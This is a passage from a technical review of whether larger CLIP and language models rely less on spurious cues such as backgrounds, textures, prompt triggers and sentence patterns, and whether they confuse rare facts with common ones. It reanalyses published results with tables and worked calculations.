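Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from photographs on the wildlife website iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on every photograph, and kept 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they called photographs with the background where the model did best the common group, and those with the background where it did worst the uncommon group. The model recognised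 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

Choosing the backgrounds this way exaggerates the gap for the model used to choose them. Some backgrounds will have seemed hard because of chance or that model's quirks, and a different model of any size would do better on them. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded ViT-B/32, and the LAION-400M images it was trained on, when they compared the effects of size and data.

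The next table shows their results for models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images. The values of k are calculated from their figures. In the model names, B, L, H, G and bigG indicate increasing size, and the final number is the width in pixels of the patches into which the model divides each image.

| Model | Common backgrounds | Uncommon backgrounds | Gap (points) | k |
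|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less prone to this shortcut. The gap roughly halved between the smallest model and the largest, but higher accuracy explains most of the change. If k had stayed at 2.4, the gap for ViT-bigG would have been 13.0 points, so greater accuracy accounts for 7.0 of the 9.4 points by which the gap shrank. The remaining 2.4 points are possible evidence that size reduces reliance on the background, but ViT-G shows no such benefit. With this many photographs, sampling error in k is about 0.1 in either direction, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

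Wang and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 after training on other collections of images:

| Training data | Gap, ViT-B/16 | Gap, ViT-L/14 | k, ViT-B/16 | k, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 17.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI's private data | 16.5 | 15.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 9.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| DFN-2B | 14.4 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

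The larger model had a smaller gap every time, but k fell clearly with only one of the five training sets and rose with OpenAI's. On this evidence, moving from the base to the large size makes a model better at recognising animals but doesn't consistently make it less dependent on the background.

Adding more images of the same kind hardly helped either. LAION-2B is about five times as large as LAION-400M, but training on it instead reduced the gap by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. The quality of the data mattered more. DataComp-1B has about half as many images as LAION-2B, but its developers filtered them more carefully. The much smaller ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B had the same k as ViT-bigG trained on LAION-2B, and a slightly smaller gap. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training data.

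### How much of the gap comes from the background

All of these figures rely on the assumption that the two groups of photographs differ only in their backgrounds. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption. They used a separate model to outline the objects in each photograph, cropped the image around one object, and replaced everything else with grey. If the background caused the whole gap, removing it should have brought the gap close to zero.

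For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap fell only from 15.0 to 8.5 points. For a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, it stayed at about 10 and 6 points respectively. The animals in the uncommon group must therefore also be harder to recognise for other reasons. For example, vultures may have their wings folded in trees and spread in the sky.

This weakens the case for an effect of size, because a larger model could narrow the gap by getting better at recognising awkward poses. It also supports the importance of training data, because the two ViT-L/14 models have the same basic design, yet removing the background nearly halved the gap for one and barely changed it for the other. Training on DataComp seems to have produced a model in which backgrounds cause little of the gap.

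Rubinstein and colleagues' method has some weaknesses. It used the correct label to decide which object to keep, though the gap was similar (8.8 points) without the label. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the frame, which could help more with distant animals. When they kept the background visible and gave a modified CLIP model the animal's outline as a guide, the gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2, but this is a weaker test because the model could still use the background.

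The same study also compares two CLIP models of different sizes from OpenAI, one with a ResNet-50 image network and the other with a larger ViT-L/14. The tests included Waterbirds, a version of ImageNet with mismatched backgrounds, and UrbanCars, where the background and a second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) can mislead a model about the type of car.

| Test | Model | Original images | Background removed |
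|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | ResNet-50 | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | ViT-L/14 | 83.6% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | ResNet-50 | 64.8% | 100% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | ViT-L/14 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Mismatched backgrounds, average | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 85.6% |
| Mismatched backgrounds, average | ViT-L/14 | 91.9% | 95.2% |

The larger model lost fewer points to misleading backgrounds on all three tests. But on Waterbirds, removing the background multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.6 for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one, so the proportional damage was nearly the same. On the mismatched backgrounds, removal multiplied the odds by 1.4 for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one, so the larger model did slightly worse by this measure. The two models also differ in design, so this comparison isolates the effect of size less well than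 the comparisons between ViT models. Unlike the models in the earlier Waterbirds and CelebA experiments, these were not trained on the shortcut being tested.

CounterAnimal is still used despite these problems. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of steering image models, uses it to test how well they handle uncommon backgrounds.

### Tracing errors to the background

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure directly which part of an image leads a model to a wrong answer. Their method works as follows:

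1. It groups the patches of an image into clusters that the model represents similarly, such as the bird, the water and the sky.
2. It stops the model from using one cluster at a time and records how much less well the image then matches the model's answer.
3. It combines these drops into a map of the regions that mattered most.
4. It compares the map with an outline of the object. If the map overlaps more with the surroundings, the error counts as background-driven.

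They applied this to a ViT-B/16 model's mistakes on CounterAnimal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the uncommon group, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% of the common photographs and 3.4% of the uncommon ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

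These figures probably understate the importance of the background. The method detects backgrounds that push the model towards the wrong answer, but a model can also fail because a helpful background is missing. Suppose it recognises polar bears partly by the snow. It might mistake a polar bear on grass for some other kind of bear. The map would attribute this answer to the bear, so the error wouldn't count as background-driven, although the missing snow had caused it. Rubinstein and colleagues' test covers such cases because it removes the background, which may be one reason it found a larger effect.

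Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR, in which every object appears in the same 20 settings, from a desert to a living room. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in every setting, which produced 33,000 images. They then made 11 altered versions of each image by flipping, rotating or cropping it, changing the viewpoint or making the object smaller, which brought the total to 396,000.

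Some of the errors are easy to understand from the backgrounds. The model classified a spider on a beach as a crab, and it classified an elephant on a railway track as a freight car when the elephant took up less of the picture.

Making the object smaller caused the most background-driven errors, because more of the image then showed the surroundings. In this condition, Agarwal and colleagues report that 32.7% of the errors made by ViT-bigG, the largest LAION-2B model they tested, were background-driven. ViT-bigG got 66.5% of the images wrong, so background-driven errors affected about 21.7% of all images. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

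| Model | Training data | Accuracy with smaller objects | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 30.1% | 35.5% | 24.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 31.0% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 33.5% | 32.7% | 21.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 32.6% | 30.2% | 20.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 31.1% | 29.6% | 20.4% |

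Among models trained on LAION-2B, the largest made about 3 points fewer background-driven errors than the smallest. Its other errors hardly changed, so here size reduced reliance on the background by more than the rise in overall accuracy would suggest. But changing the training data reduced background-driven errors slightly more, without making the model larger.

The benefit of larger models didn't appear when objects were their normal size. Accuracy rose from 59.7% for ViT-L/14 to 61.6% for ViT-bigG, but background-driven errors stayed at 6.8% of all images. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not remove reliance on backgrounds, which seems fair, though a small effect of model size remains possible.

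Patch width sometimes mattered more than either model size or training data. Two base-sized models trained on DataComp-1B, one with patches 32 pixels wide and the other with patches 16 pixels wide, had almost identical accuracy on the normal-sized objects (55.8% and 55.7%). But 23.6% of the wide-patch model's errors were background-driven, compared with 14.2% of the narrow-patch model's. With smaller objects, these shares were 50.7% and 30.5%. A small animal is more likely to share a wide patch with its surroundings, which could make the two harder to separate. In OpenAI's two base-sized models, however, narrower patches reduced the background-driven share only when the objects were smaller, and raised it slightly in the other seven conditions.

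### Two kinds of crane

These tests show which part of an image misled a model, but not whether the model had merged two concepts. The closest test of merging in image models comes from Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, who looked inside several sizes of CLIP for features that contribute to wrong answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features on each model's final representation of an image. They then estimated how much each feature j contributes to the match y between an image and a class name:

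$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here a_j is the feature's strength, so R_j is roughly how much the match would weaken if the feature were absent. For each class, Dreyer and colleagues calculated each feature's usual contribution in genuine examples. They then searched for images that strongly matched the class name but showed something else, and flagged any feature whose contribution there was more than three standard deviations above its usual level.

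After checking the flagged features by hand, they had 232 failures of four kinds:

- There were 76 words with more than one meaning, such as "crane", where the model matched a name intended for the bird with pictures of the machine.
- There were 78 compound names, such as "Egyptian cat", where an image might fit only part of the name.
- There were 21 cases where the model responded to writing in the image.
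- There were 57 spurious correlations.

Dreyer and colleagues collected the misleading images for each failure and added 50 known false cues from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), an earlier search of ImageNet by Neuhaus and colleagues. They measured how often each model scored a genuine image of the class as a better match than a misleading image, and how often it scored a genuine image above an unrelated one. Larger models consistently did better on both measures.

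Larger models also got better at rejecting unrelated images, so part of their advantage on the misleading ones probably comes from being better at classification in general. The comparison is also limited because ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 trained on the same data, but the largest model, ViT-H/14, trained on a different collection. In addition, Dreyer and colleagues found the failures by searching ViT-B/16, so the test includes cases where that model is known to do badly. Models that differ from it would tend to look better even if size had no effect.

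The models do seem to distinguish pictures of the bird from pictures of the machine, although the failure with cranes looks like concept merging. If a feature contributes far more for pictures of machines than for pictures of birds, the image representations must differ. The two concepts share the word "crane", and a model given only this word cannot determine which meaning the researcher intended, however large the model is.

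Tests that gave the models more context support this explanation. When Dreyer and colleagues replaced short class names with ImageNet's full descriptions, the score for separating genuine from misleading images rose by 0.135 for ambiguous words and 0.060 for compound names, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For spurious correlations, it changed by −0.001, well within the margin of error. A clearer description can specify which meaning of "crane" is intended, but it doesn't stop a model from associating an object with its usual surroundings.

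ViT-H/14 also represented more concepts than ViT-B/16. Dreyer and colleagues matched each autoencoder feature to the closest name on a fixed list, and found over 20% more distinct names for the larger model. Both autoencoders had the same number of features, so dictionary size can't explain the increase. The researchers attribute it to capacity, but the two models' training data also differed.

How a developer uses a model's image representations also affects its reliance on false cues. Matching images to class names was less vulnerable to spurious correlations than training a simple classifier on the same representations. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on the representations of a CLIP model for skin lesions to detect melanoma, a type of skin cancer. They found that the classifier used redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless. When they made the images redder,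 accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

They then trained a second classifier on representations with random amounts of redness added, so the cue no longer helped. Making the images redder reduced this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the first. The underlying model was the same size in both cases.

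### Misleading textures

Texture tests use images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An answer counts as correct if it matches either the shape or the texture, and shape bias is the proportion of correct answers that match the shape.

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested 83 CLIP models and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. The CLIP models generally had a stronger shape bias, but making them larger didn't always increase it. Among models trained on the same 80 million images (LAION-80M), ViT-L/14 relied more on texture than the smaller ViT-B/32, with a shape bias of 0.54 compared with 0.63.

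The pattern changed after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Among models pre-trained on LAION data and fine-tuned with images 224 pixels wide, shape bias was 0.45 for ViT-B/32, 0.43 for ViT-B/16, 0.47 for ViT-L/14 and 0.51 for ViT-H/14. Size may have helped, but image resolution had at least as large an effect. Fine-tuning ViT-H/14 on images 336 pixels wide instead of 224 reduced its shape bias from 0.51 to 0.42, below the 0.45 of the much smaller ViT-B/32 at the lower resolution. Higher resolution reduced shape bias in all seven pairs that Tu and colleagues compared, although accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs stayed the same or rose slightly.

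Tu and colleagues also used labels describing how individual ImageNet photographs differ from typical ones. On photographs with unusual backgrounds, CLIP models did about as well as other models of the same overall accuracy. Models trained on OpenAI's data did better on unusual backgrounds than those trained on LAION, which did better on unusual shapes. Increasing the number of LAION training images from 80 million to 400 million and then 2 billion raised accuracy without changing which kinds of photograph were relatively difficult.

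## Language models: whether larger ones use fewer shortcuts and confuse fewer facts

One of the best-known shortcuts in language models appears in inference tasks such as MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence whose words all appear in the first usually follows from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) wrote sentence pairs where this rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. BERT and several older models, all trained on MultiNLI, usually answered that the second sentence in such pairs did follow.

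In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pre-trained models do better on tests like this because they learn from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. When those examples were scarce, pre-trained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

The amount of pre-training matters too. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the original, trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each version on examples that fitted both a rule about a surface cue (such as whether the sentence contains "the") and one about grammar (such as the form of the main verb). The models could represent the grammatical features after little pre-training,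 but only the original preferred them to the surface cues with any regularity.

### Shortcuts in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a shortcut from examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples of a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They added a meaningless trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to every example with one of the two labels. They then added the same trigger to test inputs with the other label, so a model that followed the trigger instead of judging the review would give the wrong answer.

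Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The table shows their results for the OPT models, averaged over four datasets.

| OPT model | No trigger | Trigger word | Trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 71.1% | 57.1% |

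Most of the trend comes from the largest model, which lost 19 points with the trigger word, compared with 5 to 9 for the others. With the trigger sentence, the largest model lost slightly more points than the smallest but remained more accurate. On the odds scale used earlier for image models, the sentence divided the odds of a right answer by 6.8 for the largest model and 4.4 for the smallest, so the largest was also more easily misled by that measure.

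The rest of the evidence is weaker. Tang and colleagues also compared two sizes of GPT-2, but the smaller one had barely learned the task from the prompt. It was right only about half the time even without a trigger, so a trigger could not lower its accuracy much. In a second type of task, where models had to copy information such as a film director's name, the average loss of accuracy fell from 9.2 points for the smallest OPT model to 5.5 for the largest, which goes against the conclusion.

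Larger models may follow the trigger more because they are better at learning from prompts. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) cites a finding that larger models can follow prompt labels that contradict what they learned in pre-training, while smaller ones can't. A model that adapts readily to a few examples will also pick up patterns the user didn't intend. The trigger fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did, and nothing in the prompt contradicted it.

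A later test found no such trend. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) gave OPT models 16 examples in which one label went with long inputs and the other with short ones. The models picked up this link, but larger models did so neither more nor less consistently than smaller ones, across sizes from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. OPT dates from 2022, so neither study shows how current models would behave.

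### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Fine-tuning gives a model many more examples of a shortcut than a prompt does. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied models that associate a subject area with a particular sequence of parts of speech. A model that has learned to answer questions such as "Where is Paris located?" with a country may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence but is meaningless.

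Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact always appeared in one sentence pattern. They then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern, in that pattern with words replaced by antonyms, in a new wording with the same meaning, and in the pattern of a different subject area.

| Model | Usual pattern | Another area's pattern | Usual pattern, antonyms | New wording |
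|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The larger models performed much better with new wording. But all three models lost about half their accuracy when the pattern came from another subject area, and antonyms hardly affected any of them. Shaib and colleagues conclude that size does not reduce reliance on the pattern.

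However, the dataset left the models few other ways to predict the answer. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral sentences, such as one saying that the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the answer. If the subject is a person, the answer could be a country, an occupation or a university. In training, the pattern indicated which one to give, so using it would help a model of any size. No training example contradicted the link between the pattern and the kind of answer. The planted cue in Abbasi's experiment never failed either, and the large network there also relied on it heavily.

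They also tested models without this fine-tuning, using prompts from existing datasets. On one inference dataset, switching to another task's pattern reduced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.46 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but only from 0.84 to 0.81 for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. On a sentiment dataset, Maverick's results were erratic, falling from 0.67 to 0.22 with antonyms and rising from 0.50 to 0.67 with a new wording. The two models had different training data, and Murray and colleagues saw no clear effect of size among the Tülu 3 models, which had nearly the same training data.

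### Larger models recall rarer facts

Confusing two facts is the closest equivalent in language models to merging two concepts. A model that doesn't know who directed an obscure film might say so, invent a name, or name the director of a more famous film. Naming the other film's director would be overgeneralisation, and could happen because the model represents the two films too similarly.

Larger models make fewer factual errors overall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

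$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S - 5.19\right)$$

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Making a model ten times larger therefore improves its score as much as having well over a thousand times as many academic works on the topic.

Smith and colleagues explain this through superposition. A fact that appears more often in training has a stronger signal, and a larger model has less interference between its representations, so it can recall facts that have weaker signals. The results fit this account but don't prove it.

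The smallest models often filled gaps with whatever was common. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, but only 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same 1971 book with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in every topic. Larger models recalled less well-known papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled references was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

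These comparisons used finished models, and the larger ones may also have had more or better training data. Models with the same number of parameters differed by as much as 0.23. Smith also co-founded the company whose software checked the references. But the other researchers separately compared the software's results with human ratings, and they matched 94.4% of the ratings.

Other evidence supports this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a finding that, within the BLOOM family of models, accuracy on rare facts rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers added invented facts to the pre-training data of OLMo-2 models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The smaller models answered questions about these facts less accurately.

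It is less clear how many errors are confusions with something better known. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. But if the right answer is obscure, most random guesses would be more popular too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) allows for this by asking models to choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 44.6% to 57.1% of the questions the models got wrong. The models were therefore less likely to err when the wrong scientist was more famous, so a general preference for famous names can't explain their mistakes.

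### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A model may be more likely to get a rare fact wrong when a common fact shares its wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. In one of their datasets, several questions beginning "Where did this event happen?" have the same answer, say Dubai, and one has a different answer, say Istanbul. A model that has overgeneralised ignores the event and answers "Dubai" every time. Each fact in the training data is true, but the model combines the question from one with the answer from another.

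They found similar errors in finished models. When they asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to list outstanding female AI scientists, it included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The model had given more weight to "AI scientists" than to "female".

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that larger models make more of these errors. They measure the relative hallucination rate:

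$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare question})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common question})}$$

If R is 0, the model never gives the common answer to the rare question. If R is 1, it gives that answer equally often to both questions. They found that R rises with the logarithm of model size:

$$R(S) = \gamma\,\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

S is the number of parameters, and γ and S_c are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling in size adds the same amount to R, γ log 2. The researchers fitted similar formulas for how much more often the common fact appears and for how much of the question the two facts share. None of these formulas can hold indefinitely, because a logarithm has no upper limit and R would normally stop at 1.

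Zhang and colleagues trained the models on artificial sentences made from random tokens, so earlier training could not supply the answers. To test the effect of size, they made the common facts five times as frequent as the rare ones, and each question five times as long as the part that distinguished it. They used ten models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Five were Pythia models, and the others were versions of Phi, GPT-J, Mistral and Llama.

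They suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so absorb rare facts into common ones. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that larger models are quicker to extend the common pattern to rare cases. Both explanations reverse the usual argument about capacity, which is that small models merge facts.

The earlier paper reported rates for individual models, and these rates make the effect of size look much less certain. The first two columns of rates below are for common facts 10 and 100 times as frequent as the rare ones. The last column also includes ratios of 25 and 50.

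| Model | Parameters | R at 10 to 1 | R at 100 to 1 | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5% | 99.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6% | 98.3% | 88.8% |
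| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5% | 100% | 90.3% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3% | 100% | 90.6% |

Within the Pythia family, the average hardly changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, then rose by about 4 points. Phi-2 and the largest Pythia model have the same number of parameters, but their averages differ by 6.6 points, more than the whole range within Pythia. Much of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from differences between model families.

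The training procedure also changed with size. According to the 2025 paper's appendix, the Pythia and Phi models processed 16 examples per update, while GPT-J, Llama 2 and Mistral processed one, so the larger models received 16 times as many updates in each pass through the data. The paper is unclear about whether the models started from random parameters. Its main text says they were trained from scratch, but the appendix refers to fine-tuning on the same artificial data. If they had already been trained on ordinary text, the model families would have differed in what they had learned before the experiment.

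### Training on a knowledge graph

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about size in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. They trained models from scratch on facts from a database. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object (for example, an album, "has track" and the name of a song). Given the subject and the relation, the model had to supply the object. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it didn't match any object listed with that subject and relation in the training data.

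Hron and colleagues trained models with between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. They trained for up to 200 passes on their smallest dataset, which held about 6.5 million facts, and for up to 20 on the next, which held about 65 million.

For a given dataset, larger and longer-trained models hallucinated less. On the smallest dataset, the largest and longest-trained models still got about 5% of their training facts wrong. Always choosing the most probable answer, instead of sampling at random, cut this to about 1.5%, but the models then gave fewer of the valid answers when there were several. To bring hallucinations down to 5%, a model had to be about ten times larger than the standard rule for dividing computing power between model size and data recommends.

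Adding facts to the training data raised the hallucination rate for a model of any given size. Each fact appeared once per pass and few could be inferred from others, so more data meant more to memorise, whereas more text usually improves a language model by giving it further examples of the same patterns. On facts the models hadn't seen, the hallucination rate never fell below 50%, and it eventually rose when training continued beyond about 20 passes.

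### Why the two studies disagree

The models in these two studies had to compress their training data to very different degrees. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the smallest model in the knowledge-graph study could store only about 1.7 bits for each of 6.5 million facts, which is far too little. The largest could store about 890 bits per fact on that dataset and 89 on the next, so the extra parameters removed a shortage of storage space.

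The models in the overshadowing experiments all seem to have had room for the rare facts, so extra size would have helped little. The 2025 paper gives the size of the artificial dataset as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another. Even if the larger figure is right and every token was random, storing the data would take only about 300 million bits, and the smallest Pythia model could store nearly 600 million.

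The studies also measured different errors. In the knowledge-graph study, any wrong object counted, and the researchers did not arrange for a common fact to compete with each rare one. Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where the common answer replaced the rare one, then divided by how well the model knew the common fact. A larger model can do worse on that measure while making fewer errors overall. Suppose two models answer the same questions as follows:

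| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Common question, common answer | 50% | 95% |
| Rare question, right answer | 10% | 35% |
| Rare question, common answer | 30% | 60% |
| Rare question, some other answer | 60% | 5% |
| R | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The large model has the higher R, although it is wrong about the rare fact less often (65% of the time, compared with 90% for the small model). Most of the large model's errors are confusions with the common fact, while most of the small model's are arbitrary. Both studies could therefore be right about what they measured.

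Differences in training may also explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues report 40 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is no more than a sixth of the peak rates in the knowledge-graph study. A rare fact then has few chances to change the model, and a large pre-trained model may learn the common pattern but not the exception. A clearer test would train several sizes from one family from scratch, with the same procedure and the same balance of common and rare facts, until they stopped improving on both.

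### Whether the rare fact is still there

If overshadowing merged the two questions completely, no method of reading the model's output could separate them. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that suggests otherwise. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the full question, such as "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?"
2. The method hides one word at a time and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without it.
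3. If hiding a word makes little difference, the model may be ignoring that word.
4. The method then favours answers that become more probable when the word is present.

The last step scores each candidate answer y by

$$\log p(y \mid \text{full question}) - \log p(y \mid \text{question with the word hidden})$$

Suppose a model gives the common answer a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.3. With the word "African" hidden, these become 0.8 and 0.05. Including the word therefore multiplies the common answer's probability by 0.75 and the right answer's by 6, so the method chooses the right answer, though the model would ordinarily give the common one.

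Without retraining, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about when events happened, and from 20.8% to 46.8% on the artificial data. In the cases it corrected, the model had represented the difference between the questions but given it too little weight. Retraining the last layer of image networks led to a similar conclusion about birds and backgrounds. Some of the remaining errors could come from merging, or from facts the model never learned.

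The 2024 paper also found that stronger weight decay increased overshadowing. This is what we would expect from Prieto and colleagues' results, since weight decay made their toy network share structure between related words even when it had room to separate them. The 2024 finding also shows that overshadowing can change while the number of parameters stays the same.

### Errors that look like knowledge

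Knowledge overshadowing involves facts the model has seen. A model can also use a spurious correlation to guess facts it has never seen. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* that larger models don't solve this problem. They invented 20,000 people, each with a name, birthplace, university, employer and other attributes. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise it was random. For example, most people with surnames ending in "kov" might come from Russia.

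They trained models similar to GPT-2, with between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, on 10,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about people in this group and to respond "I don't know" about people outside it. As ρ increased, the models answered fewer questions about people in the group correctly and responded "I don't know" about fewer people outside it. The larger models showed the same decline.

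Accuracy on known people fell as ρ increased, even though guessing from the surname would have been right more often. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to refuse some questions about people they knew, because strangers had similar names. If so, the fall reflects this type of fine-tuning more than the models' memory.

All the models in this experiment also had more than enough capacity. The 10,000 people have only 60,000 attributes between them, so even the smallest model could store thousands of bits for each one. The experiment therefore shows only that more capacity doesn't help when a model already has enough, which is consistent with the knowledge-graph study.

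The link between names and attributes also made errors harder to detect. Detection methods often look for signs of uncertainty, such as low confidence in an answer. If 99% of the people in the training data with names ending in "-kov" came from Russia, a model that has learned this will be about 99% confident that a new person with such a name is Russian. That estimate is sensible, but the model is nearly as confident in it as in a memorised fact, so no confidence threshold reliably separates the two. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified class of models that fit all their training data and still generalise well. A model that only memorised its training data would be easy to check, because it would not give confident answers about people outside that data, but it would be useless for anything new.

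They looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, using factual questions with known answers. As a stand-in for ρ, they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was greater, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident and gave the same answer more consistently. In the two smaller models, most detection methods did little better than chance on the answers with the greatest overlap. Answers closely associated with the question may also be right more often, so higher confidence isn't necessarily a fault. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

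*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that errors caused by association occur mainly with popular subjects. Checks that rate a model's answers as more reliable when the subject is well known will therefore often miss these errors.

Hron and colleagues compared model sizes and found that hallucinations were harder to detect in larger models. Their measure combines the share of hallucinations that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and the second share depends on how common hallucinations are. For example, if a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, 84% of its warnings will be correct when 40% of a model's answers are wrong, but only 30% will be correct when 5% are wrong. A larger model's hallucinations could therefore score as harder to detect partly because there are fewer of them.

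## Whether larger models spread narrow training too widely

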